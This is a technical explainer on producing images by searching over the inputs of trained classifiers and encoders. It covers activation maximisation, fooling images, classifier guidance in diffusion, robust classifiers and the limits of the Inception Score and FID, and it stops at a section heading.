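# Generating new data with classifiers, encoders and autoencoders

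## What does a trained model need before it can produce new data?

Classifiers, encoders and autoencoders are neural networks that take in data, such as photographs, and compute a label, a compact description, or a copy of the input. They are not trained to produce new data, but researchers have used them for it, sometimes by searching for an input to which a trained network gives a high score, and sometimes by attaching further parts. The quality of the results depends largely on what the trained network already provides and what has to come from elsewhere.

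### What each network computes

A classifier assigns its input x to one of K classes. Its last layer gives a raw score for each class, the logit lⱼ, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y = j | x) = exp(lⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ)

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct class | x) over a set of labelled examples. Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, learned this way from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) points out that subtracting the same function of x from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. So training determines how the classes compare for a given picture but not the overall level of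 the logits, which could have separated plausible pictures from implausible ones.

An encoder maps an input to a code, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the input. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar codes, reduces a 224 by 224 colour image from 150,528 numbers to 512. Many images must therefore share nearly the same code, and the encoder provides no way to select one of them.

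A decoder maps a code back to data. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input as closely as possible. If both are linear, the best they can do is keep the directions along which the data vary most, as the older statistical method of principal component analysis does. Chen explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) that nonlinear networks extend this from flat subspaces to curved surfaces.

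### Three requirements for a generator

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model as a network that approximates the unknown distribution behind a dataset, so that one can draw new examples from the approximation. Such a model needs a procedure that ends in data space, producing a complete picture or sentence rather than a label. It also needs a distribution to draw from, which supplies the randomness that the procedure turns into plausible data. Finally, it needs coverage, which means its outputs should be about as varied as the data. A search for the best-scoring output may lack coverage because it can return much the same thing every time.

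Coverage has a precise counterpart in the most common training objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model distribution:

KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = average over real data of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

If the model gives zero probability to a region where real data occur, the divergence is infinite, so minimising it pushes the model to put some probability everywhere the data are. Other objectives give weaker protection against missing parts of the data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator may end up making only a few kinds of convincing picture, a failure known as mode collapse.

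| Network | Way to reach data space | Distribution to draw from | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | None, though its gradients can steer a search over inputs | None over inputs | Nothing in training calls for it |
| Encoder | None, though its gradients can steer a search over inputs | None over inputs or codes | Real data give varied codes, but the encoder holds no record of how often each occurs |
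| Autoencoder | The decoder | None over codes | It reproduces varied inputs, but only when given their codes |

The autoencoder looks closest to a generator because its decoder outputs pictures, but the decoder is trained only on codes that the encoder computes from real data. These codes may occupy a small, irregular part of the space of possible codes. According to Lai and colleagues, decoding random codes usually gives meaningless output.

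Researchers have tried to supply the missing parts by searching over the inputs to a classifier or encoder, by feeding noise through an encoder or autoencoder, and by training a variational autoencoder, whose objective keeps the codes close to a known distribution (the prior). Most recently, they have run a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise, in the feature space of a recognition encoder.

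### The densest point and the typical draw

A sample's probability alone does not make it good in high dimensions, so one cannot generate data by searching for the most probable input.

A probability density gives each point a value, the probability per unit of volume around it. The mode is the point where the density is highest, and a typical sample is the kind of point that random draws give. On a single bell curve, the two lie close together. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If we draw each number independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the mode is the point where every number is 0, so a draw's distance from the mode is the length of its vector. Each squared number averages 1, so the squared length averages 3,072 and the length is about √3,072, or 55. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, and nearly every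 draw has a length between 53 and 58.

Yet the density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is greatest at the origin, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ (roughly 10⁶⁶⁷) times the density at a typical draw. Draws almost never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 55.

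Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) gave a visual version of the example in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If a normal distribution is centred on a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. They suspected that trained models behave similarly. Glow, a generative model that can compute densities, gives photographs of house numbers a higher density than the photographs of animals and vehicles it was trained on, but its samples never look like house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though nobody had seen it generate that image.

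### Searching over inputs

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Input search, also called activation maximisation, does the opposite. One freezes the network, starts from noise or from an existing picture, computes how a chosen score f (a logit, for instance) would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η ∇f(xₖ)

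Here η is the step size and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. Repeating the step hundreds of times gives an input with a very high score, but the input may not be realistic. Fleuret explains why in the lecture *Optimizing inputs*, using human heights as an example. Hardly any men are three metres tall, but a three-metre human would be far more likely to be a man than a two-metre human would. A classifier estimates the probability of "man" given the height, so maximising its score leads to ever greater heights. A generator instead needs the probability of the height given "man". The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for implausible inputs from f. This penalty is a prior that the researcher adds, so any realism it brings does not come from the classifier alone.

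The same procedure produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network produce errors. It starts from a correctly classified photograph and changes the pixels to increase the network's error. Fleuret did this to a photograph of a Weimaraner dog with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and after seven steps the predicted class was "sundial". The final change amounted to about 1% of the image's overall magnitude, and people cannot see it. By contrast, 1,000 random changes, each twice as large, did not alter the label. The directions that cause errors are rare, but following the gradient finds them directly. This seriously hinders generation, because a search that starts from noise can raise the score through the same invisible patterns without ever forming an object. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the usual outcome for encoders as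 an image whose code matches the target almost perfectly but in which people see only noise.

### Scores, noise and diffusion

A different gradient, the score function, points towards more probable data. It is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log density with respect to the data, and is unrelated to a classifier's logits, which are also called scores. Any network that outputs a single number E(x), called an energy, defines a density p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where lower energy means higher probability. The normalising constant Z makes the total probability equal one, and computing it would require an integral over every possible image. The score is −∇E(x), which doesn't depend on Z, so it can be computed without that integral.

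Following the score alone leads to a mode, however. For the standard normal distribution the score at x is simply −x, and a point that keeps moving along it ends at the origin, the one place where no sample lies. A sampler has to add randomness. The simplest such procedure, Langevin dynamics, repeats

x ← x + η ∇ log p(x) + √(2η) ε

with a fresh standard normal draw ε each time. In 3,072 dimensions the inward pull and the outward push of the noise balance at a length of about 55, which is where the samples are.

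Diffusion models build on this idea. They define a gradual corruption of the data, in which a clean image x₀ becomes

xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

and the share of noise grows with t until almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. This is enough to obtain the score at every noise level: if x̂₀ is the average of all clean images that could have led to xₜ, weighted by their probability, the score is (αₜ x̂₀ − xₜ) / σₜ².

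Sampling then runs backwards from pure noise, repeating an update that *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) describes informally as a linear term plus the score plus noise. Early steps settle the picture's coarse layout, and later steps settle its detail. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, the results would follow the data distribution. In practice, estimating the score with a network and taking a finite number of steps both introduce errors.

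This arrangement meets all three requirements. The noise already has the shape of an image, so the process ends in data space. The starting distribution is a known normal distribution. Training on noisy versions of the whole dataset, with random starting points, gives coverage. However, the starting noise has to be typical. *StressDream* (2026), a study of video generators, reports blurred people and people who turn into vehicles when the noise comes from outside the typical shell, even where the normal distribution has higher density.

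The noise added during sampling also matters. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, ran the reverse process normally up to a chosen point, then continued without fresh noise while keeping the score term at full strength. (Proper deterministic samplers also leave out the noise, but they halve the score term to compensate.) The resulting images had higher densities than ordinary samples, but they were blank, cartoon-like or blurry, depending on when the noise stopped. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its density under the model. For natural images, the region around the mode seems to contain pictures with little detail, and good samplers don't produce images from that region.

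### Measuring the samples

Two automatic measures dominate the literature on image generation, and both pass the generated pictures through a recognition network, normally a version of Inception. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score:

IS = exp( average over generated x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y | x) is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over all generated images. The score is high when each image gets a confident label and the labels differ from image to image. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1 to 1,000. The formula doesn't use real images, so a generator that repeated a single confidently classified image per class could reach the maximum. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) constructed a one-dimensional case with two overlapping classes in which the highest-scoring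 generator outputs only plus and minus infinity, where the classifier is most confident. This generator scores higher than the true data.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, replaced the labels with a comparison to real data. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID) takes the 2,048 numbers that Inception-v3 computes in its last pooling layer, just before the logits, for a large set of real images and usually 50,000 generated ones. It summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

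FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

This is the squared distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. A lower distance is better, and unlike the Inception Score, the distance rises steadily as one adds noise, blur or unrelated images to a set of real faces.

FID remains the standard measure, but it has known weaknesses. It is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance, even if they differ in other ways. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a normal distribution and a uniform one. FID also describes a whole set of images, and it can worsen while the individual images improve. Lee and Kim (2026) give an example in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* When Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, took more denoising steps, its pictures scored higher on a measure of human preference, but their FID against a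 set of everyday photographs got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in feature space, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object.

A score that relies on a recognition network can miss differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, because training for recognition makes features insensitive to them, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance and reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so the generated pictures are better than real ones by this measure, although people can still easily tell them apart. When they averaged the distance over six recognition networks,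 scaled so that the real validation photographs score 1, their best generator scored 1.89.

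## What comes out when a classifier is searched for its strongest example?

Searching a classifier for a picture of one class takes only a few lines of code. Fleuret does it with VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The search starts from a 224 by 224 image of faint random noise and takes 250 gradient steps. Each step changes the pixels so as to raise the logit for "paper towel" and lower a penalty on fine detail. The penalty compares the image with a blurred copy of itself at several sizes:

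h(x) = Σₛ ‖δˢ(x) − g ∗ δˢ(x)‖²

Here δˢ(x) is the image after s halvings of its resolution, and g is the blur. Blurring barely changes a smooth image, so smooth images have a low penalty. The penalty makes large parts of objects appear in searches for "bathtub" and "lipstick", which otherwise end in strange images full of fine texture. The pictures have improved since 2009 mainly because researchers found better terms to add to the score.

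### The first searches

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method as activation maximisation. They wanted to know what makes a hidden unit (one of the numbers a network computes in its inner layers) respond strongly. Their networks were not classifiers. They had learned without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12 by 12 patches of natural images. The search solved

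x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's activation and ρ is the average length of a training example, taken as a vector. After each gradient step they rescaled the image to that length, which stops the search from raising the activation through contrast alone.

They tried nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation is a complicated function that could have had many peaks. The agreement makes a unit easier to explain, but it also makes the search a poor generator, because it produces little variety. One of their networks, a deep belief network, could also generate images, so they could keep a unit switched on and draw samples. Those samples could look like training examples, whereas the search produced something closer to parts of images.

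Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the search to the outputs of an ImageNet classifier. They maximised

S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the logit of class c and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise, and added the average training image at the end. The classes were recognisable, though one image would combine several aspects of an object's appearance. They chose the logit over the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability merely by lowering the logits of the other classes. When they tried the probability anyway, the pictures were less distinct. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also reports better pictures from logits, but it leaves open whether this explanation is right or whether softmax is simply harder to optimise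 through.

### Fooling images

An image can score highly for a class without looking like a member of it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for high-scoring images mainly by simulated evolution. Their program keeps the best image so far for each class, alters a randomly chosen one, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the altered image scores higher. With a classifier of handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

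They suspected that the small digit dataset had caused the result, so they repeated the experiment with AlexNet, trained on the far larger ImageNet dataset. When every pixel could change independently, the search did worse than it had on digits. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. They then drew the images with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence rose to 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. People would not have guessed the intended class from the image, but once told it, they could often find a clue, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control".

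The same drawing method could produce recognizable pictures when people did the selecting instead of a classifier. On the website Picbreeder, people used it to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first guess often matched the names they gave the results. An image can get a high score from a classifier by containing features that separate one class from the other 999, even if it lacks much of what a typical object contains. Repeating an element can also raise the score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies, the confidence dropped a little in many of the images.

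Searches kept finding new images that fooled the digit classifier, even after many rounds of retraining it on earlier fooling images labelled as such. Some images also fooled a second network that had started from different random weights or had a different design, so the weakness is not entirely specific to one network.

### Why the search leaves the data

One might blame these results on bad training, but a perfect classifier has a version of the same problem. Suppose the data are single numbers from two equally common classes. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, written N(−1, 1), and class B follows N(+1, 1). The log-odds for B, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, are

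log [p(B | x) / p(A | x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

and the exact classifier is p(B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

| x | Probability of B given x | Density of class B at x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

The log-odds, 2x, have no maximum, so a search that climbs them never stops. As with the three-metre human, the classifier's near certainty at x = 10 is correct, but such points almost never occur.

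Adding the log density of the data repairs this. By Bayes' rule,

log p(B | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | B) + log p(B)

and log p(B) is a constant, so the sum is greatest where class B is densest, at x = 1. The gradients show how the two terms balance. The classifier contributes 1 − tanh x, which is always positive, and the density contributes tanh x − x. At x = 1 these are about +0.24 and −0.24.

The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used does something cruder. Maximising 2x − λx² gives x = 1/λ, so λ = 1 happens to return the right answer, and λ = 0.1 returns x = 10. Nothing in the classifier's probabilities helps one choose λ. (Later work tries to read an estimate of log p(x) from the overall level of the logits.)

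Even with the correct density, the search isn't a generator, because it returns x = 1 every time. The two gradients add up to 1 − x, which is the score function of N(1, 1), so Langevin dynamics with this score would sample correctly from class B. For photographs, nobody can write down p(x), and the additions researchers have tried are all substitutes for it.

### Priors made by hand

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, found that starting from noise and searching for a "banana" image worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural ones, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. The resulting pictures could then show what a classifier had learned to associate with a class. Pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without one.

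They also tried this without choosing a class. They fed a photograph to the network, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever activity that layer already had. If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first change makes it look more like one, the layer responds more strongly, and after many steps there is a detailed bird in the sky. Animals appeared often because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. The code became known as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it, according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Much of the composition in such pictures comes from the starting photograph. Horizons, for example, tended to fill with towers and pagodas.

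*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained clearer images by combining several penalties. The Distill article later explained why one needs them. Many networks reduce an image's resolution by moving their filters several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring values. When the gradient passes back through these steps it acquires a checkerboard pattern, which may be an important source of the noise, although the article doesn't claim a full explanation. It describes two kinds of hand-made remedy:

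- Frequency penalties act on fine detail directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or by blurring the image at each step. They also weaken real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid then stops paying off.

Another trick is to take steps in the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, instead of in its pixels. This changes which of the best-scoring images the search is likely to reach, but not which images score best.

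These methods made it possible to picture what each part of GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier of the Inception family, responds to. Google's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, describes a progression from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. However, a single picture can mislead. One unit's picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. When the article's search produced several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that strongly activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

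The hand-made priors don't constrain how many parts an object has or where they go. Fleuret's search for "king crab" gives recognisable legs and rectangular shapes that probably come from the plates and tables in photographs of cooked crab, but such pictures have the wrong number of parts in the wrong arrangement. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016) offer an explanation in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*. They describe a probabilistic model of images whose inference steps match the operations of a convolutional classifier. In this model, the image that maximises a class score is a sum of patches, each showing the object in the pose that suits that patch best. The strongest image for "cat" should therefore contain several cats in different poses. This is consistent with the pictures that Simonyan and colleagues published and with the finding that repeated elements raise confidence.

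These techniques are still used, now often on directions or features inside a network instead of single units. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties on large pixel values and total variation with random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain search often produces high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, and that adding random rotation, scaling and cropping produces pictures consistent with photographs of the same concept. Robust training is a different remedy that changes the classifier instead of the search.

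### Priors learned from data

Instead of describing natural images by hand, one can train a second network on them. In 2017 Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put the earlier methods and their own into one update rule:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇ log p(xₜ) + ε₂ ∇ log p(y = c | xₜ) + ε₃ z

The ε₁ term makes the image look more like a natural image of any kind. The ε₂ term moves it towards class c, using a classifier's gradient. The last term adds noise z, drawn from a standard normal distribution and scaled by ε₃, so that repeated steps explore different images. Fooling images correspond to (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0). The penalty on ‖x‖² corresponds to (λ, 1, 0), with a normal distribution used in place of the distribution of natural images.

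To estimate the first gradient they used a denoising autoencoder, a network R that learns to remove added noise of variance σ². For small σ,

∇ log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

which is the relation that diffusion models also use. Applied directly to pixels, though, it worked badly here, because the autoencoder modelled the data poorly and the chain of images changed slowly.

Searching over codes worked better. The codes were AlexNet's inner features h, which a generator G had learned to turn back into photographs. G was trained with a second network, as in a GAN, to make its output realistic. The search passes G(h) to a classifier and sends the gradient back through the classifier and G to update h. An earlier version with only a simple penalty on h gave realistic pictures, but they all looked much alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, every image was a close-up against a green background,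 closely resembling the training photographs with the highest class scores.

A separate denoising autoencoder for the codes barely improved this. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by reusing the networks they already had. They decoded h into an image, encoded the image again, and moved h slightly towards the result. The best version produced varied images at 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and many of the images were nearly photorealistic. Its settings were ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. With so little noise, the method barely resembles the sampler that the theory describes, and different kinds of cardoon are not guaranteed to appear as often as they do in the data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that proper sampling needs noise, but found that larger amounts often made the images worse.

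Swapping parts shows fairly well what each one contributed. Leaving the GAN objective out of G's training made its images blurrier, so their sharpness came at least partly from that objective. Replacing the classifier with one for 205 kinds of scene gave plausible hotel rooms and alleys, though G had not trained on those categories. With a captioning network instead, the method could follow simple descriptions, but it failed for "people" and "giraffe", which are not among ImageNet's categories, and produced fooling images again. The classifier determines what is drawn, within the range of images the generator can produce. A recognition network also has a second role here, because the codes that G decodes are AlexNet's features.

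### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model provides a much better first term, because it learns the score function at every noise level. Let pₜ be the distribution of images after the noise of step t. Bayes' rule then gives

∇ log pₜ(x | y) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used in 2021 to steer an image generator, has all the terms of the plug-and-play rule. At each denoising step, it adds the first gradient, which comes from the diffusion model, to the second, which comes from a classifier. The sampler supplies the noise.

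Practitioners usually multiply the classifier's gradient by a weight w, which favours images that get a confident label but reduces variety somewhat. How far this distorts the result depends on the score. In the two-class example, maximising log p(x) + w log p(B | x) with w = 10 moves the peak from 1 to only about 1.65, because the log probability flattens out as it approaches zero. Using the log-odds with the same weight moves the peak to 21, even though the prior is correct, because the log-odds grow without limit.

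The classifier also has to handle noisy images. One can train it on them, or apply an ordinary network to the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do the latter with features of DINOv3, a recognition encoder. For a feature with activation s(x), they aim to sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

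This distribution has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural images than any other with the same average activation. A penalised search instead finds only the densest point of a similar distribution, in which the penalty replaces log p(x).

They compared guided diffusion with MACO, a recent form of penalised search, on 100 randomly chosen features. They tuned the methods to produce nearly equal activations, averaging 16.2 for guided diffusion and 16.5 for MACO. Four raters saw four images per feature without knowing the method, and judged on a scale from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. Guided diffusion averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Because the activations were so close, the improvement must come from the prior and the sampling. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that a prior over natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

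### The claim that ordinary classifiers are good generators

*Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators* (Wang and Torr, 2022) claimed results competitive with diffusion models and GANs. Its table for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels lists an FID of 6.88 for the paper's method, 6.95 for BigGAN-deep (a GAN), 12.00 for Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model with classifier guidance, and 134.69 for DeepDream. If ordinary classifiers really produced these results, they would contain far more information about the distribution of images than their training objective requires.

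The method is an ordinary input search, except that each candidate image passes through a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, before it reaches the classifier. The search changes the input x to lower the classification loss of f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is the masked autoencoder. It starts at 64 by 64 pixels and doubles the resolution twice over about 3,000 steps. By default, it optimises against two classifiers at once, Inception and a vision transformer.

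Two further losses encourage variety. One penalises similarity between images of the same class. The other feeds the real images of each class through the classifier, records the mean and variance of its features, and pushes the generated images to match them:

L = ‖mean(generated) − μ_c‖² + ‖variance(generated) − σ_c²‖²

Wang and Torr tested the search without the masked autoencoder, and it produced no meaningful pictures. So the classifier supplied a direction towards each class and a set of features for comparing images, while the masked autoencoder, which had been trained on photographs to complete photographs, supplied most of what makes the pictures look natural. Some of the variety also comes from the training images, through the recorded means and variances. Wang and Torr rightly argue that GANs and diffusion models also exploit the training data, but samples from those models aren't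 presented as evidence of what a classifier had already learned.

The FID is also hard to trust, because the method uses Inception, the network behind the FID, in its search and matches means and variances of classifier features. Optimising something so close to the measure can produce a good score without equally good pictures, as happened with the generators that Yang and colleagues trained directly on the Fréchet distance. The table also labels only this FID "differentiable", so it may not be comparable with the others. The Inception Score of 326 has a similar problem, because the search optimised the confidence of that kind of network.

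The combination is still interesting because neither a classifier nor a masked autoencoder is a generator by itself, yet together they produced recognisable images without any new training. The method also worked with text prompts when CLIP replaced the classifier. But these results are weak evidence for the paper's stronger conclusion that classifiers have learned the data distribution.

### Can one trust the pictures as explanations?

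People usually run these searches to understand a network, but a recognisable picture can still mislead them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures can be faked. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image from a search. A "feather" unit responds to photographs as before, but for search images the circuit passes on another unit's response, so a search for "feather" might produce a donut. They could also make the searches produce the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

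That requires someone to tamper with the network, but their second test used an unaltered one. If a search image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a search image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat needn't have the texture of a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, because they respond to parts of objects.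 The test covered only one search method and the final layer of one older classifier, so it doesn't show whether searches with stronger priors have the same problem.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that a better search cannot remove. Suppose we know exactly where a function f has its maximum and minimum, and both values. If we guess the midpoint of those values everywhere, we are never wrong by more than half the range. They showed that for neural networks in general, no other way of using this knowledge guarantees a smaller error, because there is always a network with the same maximum and minimum for which the guess is at least that wrong somewhere. The guarantee improves only under strong assumptions, for instance that f is a straight line in one variable, as the log-odds are in the two-class example. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier to predict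 from their extremes, but the search itself cannot show that. They recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and checking those with other methods.

*Probing the Probes* found that search images agree with photographs of the same concept. That is compatible with all this, because the finding is about how the images look to people, while the layer-by-layer test is about how the network processes them.

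The score is also not a reliable guide to how recognisable a picture is. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied input search to a model that predicts brain responses, looking for images that would strongly activate the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. Repeated runs produced face-like images, but the clearest face, with a well-defined eye, nose and mouth, did not have the highest predicted activation. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye from several runs. That is sensible for an illustration, but it brings back the human selection that was decisive on Picbreeder, so some of the resemblance to a face comes from the person choosing.

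## Why do robust classifiers yield recognisable pictures?

Researchers developed adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples, but it also lets input search produce recognisable pictures of objects without a penalty on fine detail or a second network.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance ε:

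min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ is the network's weights, L is the cross-entropy, and δ is a change to the image x, whose label is y. Training alternates between adjusting δ and adjusting θ. With the weights fixed, it takes a few gradient steps on δ to increase the loss, shortening δ whenever its length exceeds ε. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With seven gradient steps on δ, each weight update takes roughly eight times the usual computation.

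The gradient with respect to the input has one number for each pixel value, so we can display it as a picture. For an ordinary classifier, this picture looks like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues noticed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the gradients of robust classifiers highlight features that people also find relevant. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

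### Pictures from one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this property to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Their classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard design, trained on ImageNet with ε = 3. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an image, alters each number by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 brightness steps.

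The search always gives the same result from the same starting point, so generating different pictures requires different starting points. For each class, the method fits a normal distribution to the training images at a quarter of their resolution and draws a blurry seed from it. It then takes 60 gradient steps of length 1 to lower the loss for that class, staying within a distance of 40 from the seed. The seed provides colours and a rough layout from real pictures of the class, and the classifier adds the features that make it look like a particular object.

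The distance of 40 is about 13 times the ε used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the changes the classifier had learned to resist. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect for a robust network's inner features. Searching for an image that strongly activates a single unit gave recognisable patterns without any of the usual penalties, even when the search started from random noise.

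To fill in missing parts of photographs, Santurkar and colleagues used another robust classifier, trained on nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet. They replaced a patch with the image's average colour and searched for an image x′ that minimises

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes outside the patch. Many results closely resembled the original photographs. Others were plausible but different, and some were clearly wrong.

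To sharpen small images, they enlarged them eightfold and searched nearby images for one with a higher class score. The results looked much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images, but were hardly closer to the true photographs. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, was 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, which corresponds to about 5% less squared error. The search mostly adds detail that fits the class, which may not be the detail that was lost.

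### The Inception Score objection

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score on ImageNet (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| Inception Score on CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |
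| FID on ImageNet (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | not given |

The classifier's higher Inception Score in the first row is weak evidence that it generates better images than the best GAN. The score rewards confident classification, which is exactly what the search maximises. Barratt and Sharma had already exploited this by starting from random noise and taking 100 tiny steps along the gradient of the Inception network itself, cycling through the 1,000 classes. The resulting images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000 but did not look like photographs.

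Santurkar and colleagues used a different network for their search, but adversarial patterns often carry over between networks, and they give this as a likely reason for their high Inception Score. Their images do far worse than BigGAN's on FID, which compares generated images with real ones. The image sizes also differed slightly, and size affects the Inception Score considerably, since BigGAN scores only 166.5 at 128 by 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the method did worse even on the Inception Score, perhaps because searching for one of ten broad classes does not produce images that Inception confidently assigns to one of its 1,000 narrower classes.

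So the claim to have beaten GANs doesn't hold up. Still, people can recognise what these pictures show, even though the classifier behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so the search evidently doesn't depend on high accuracy.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

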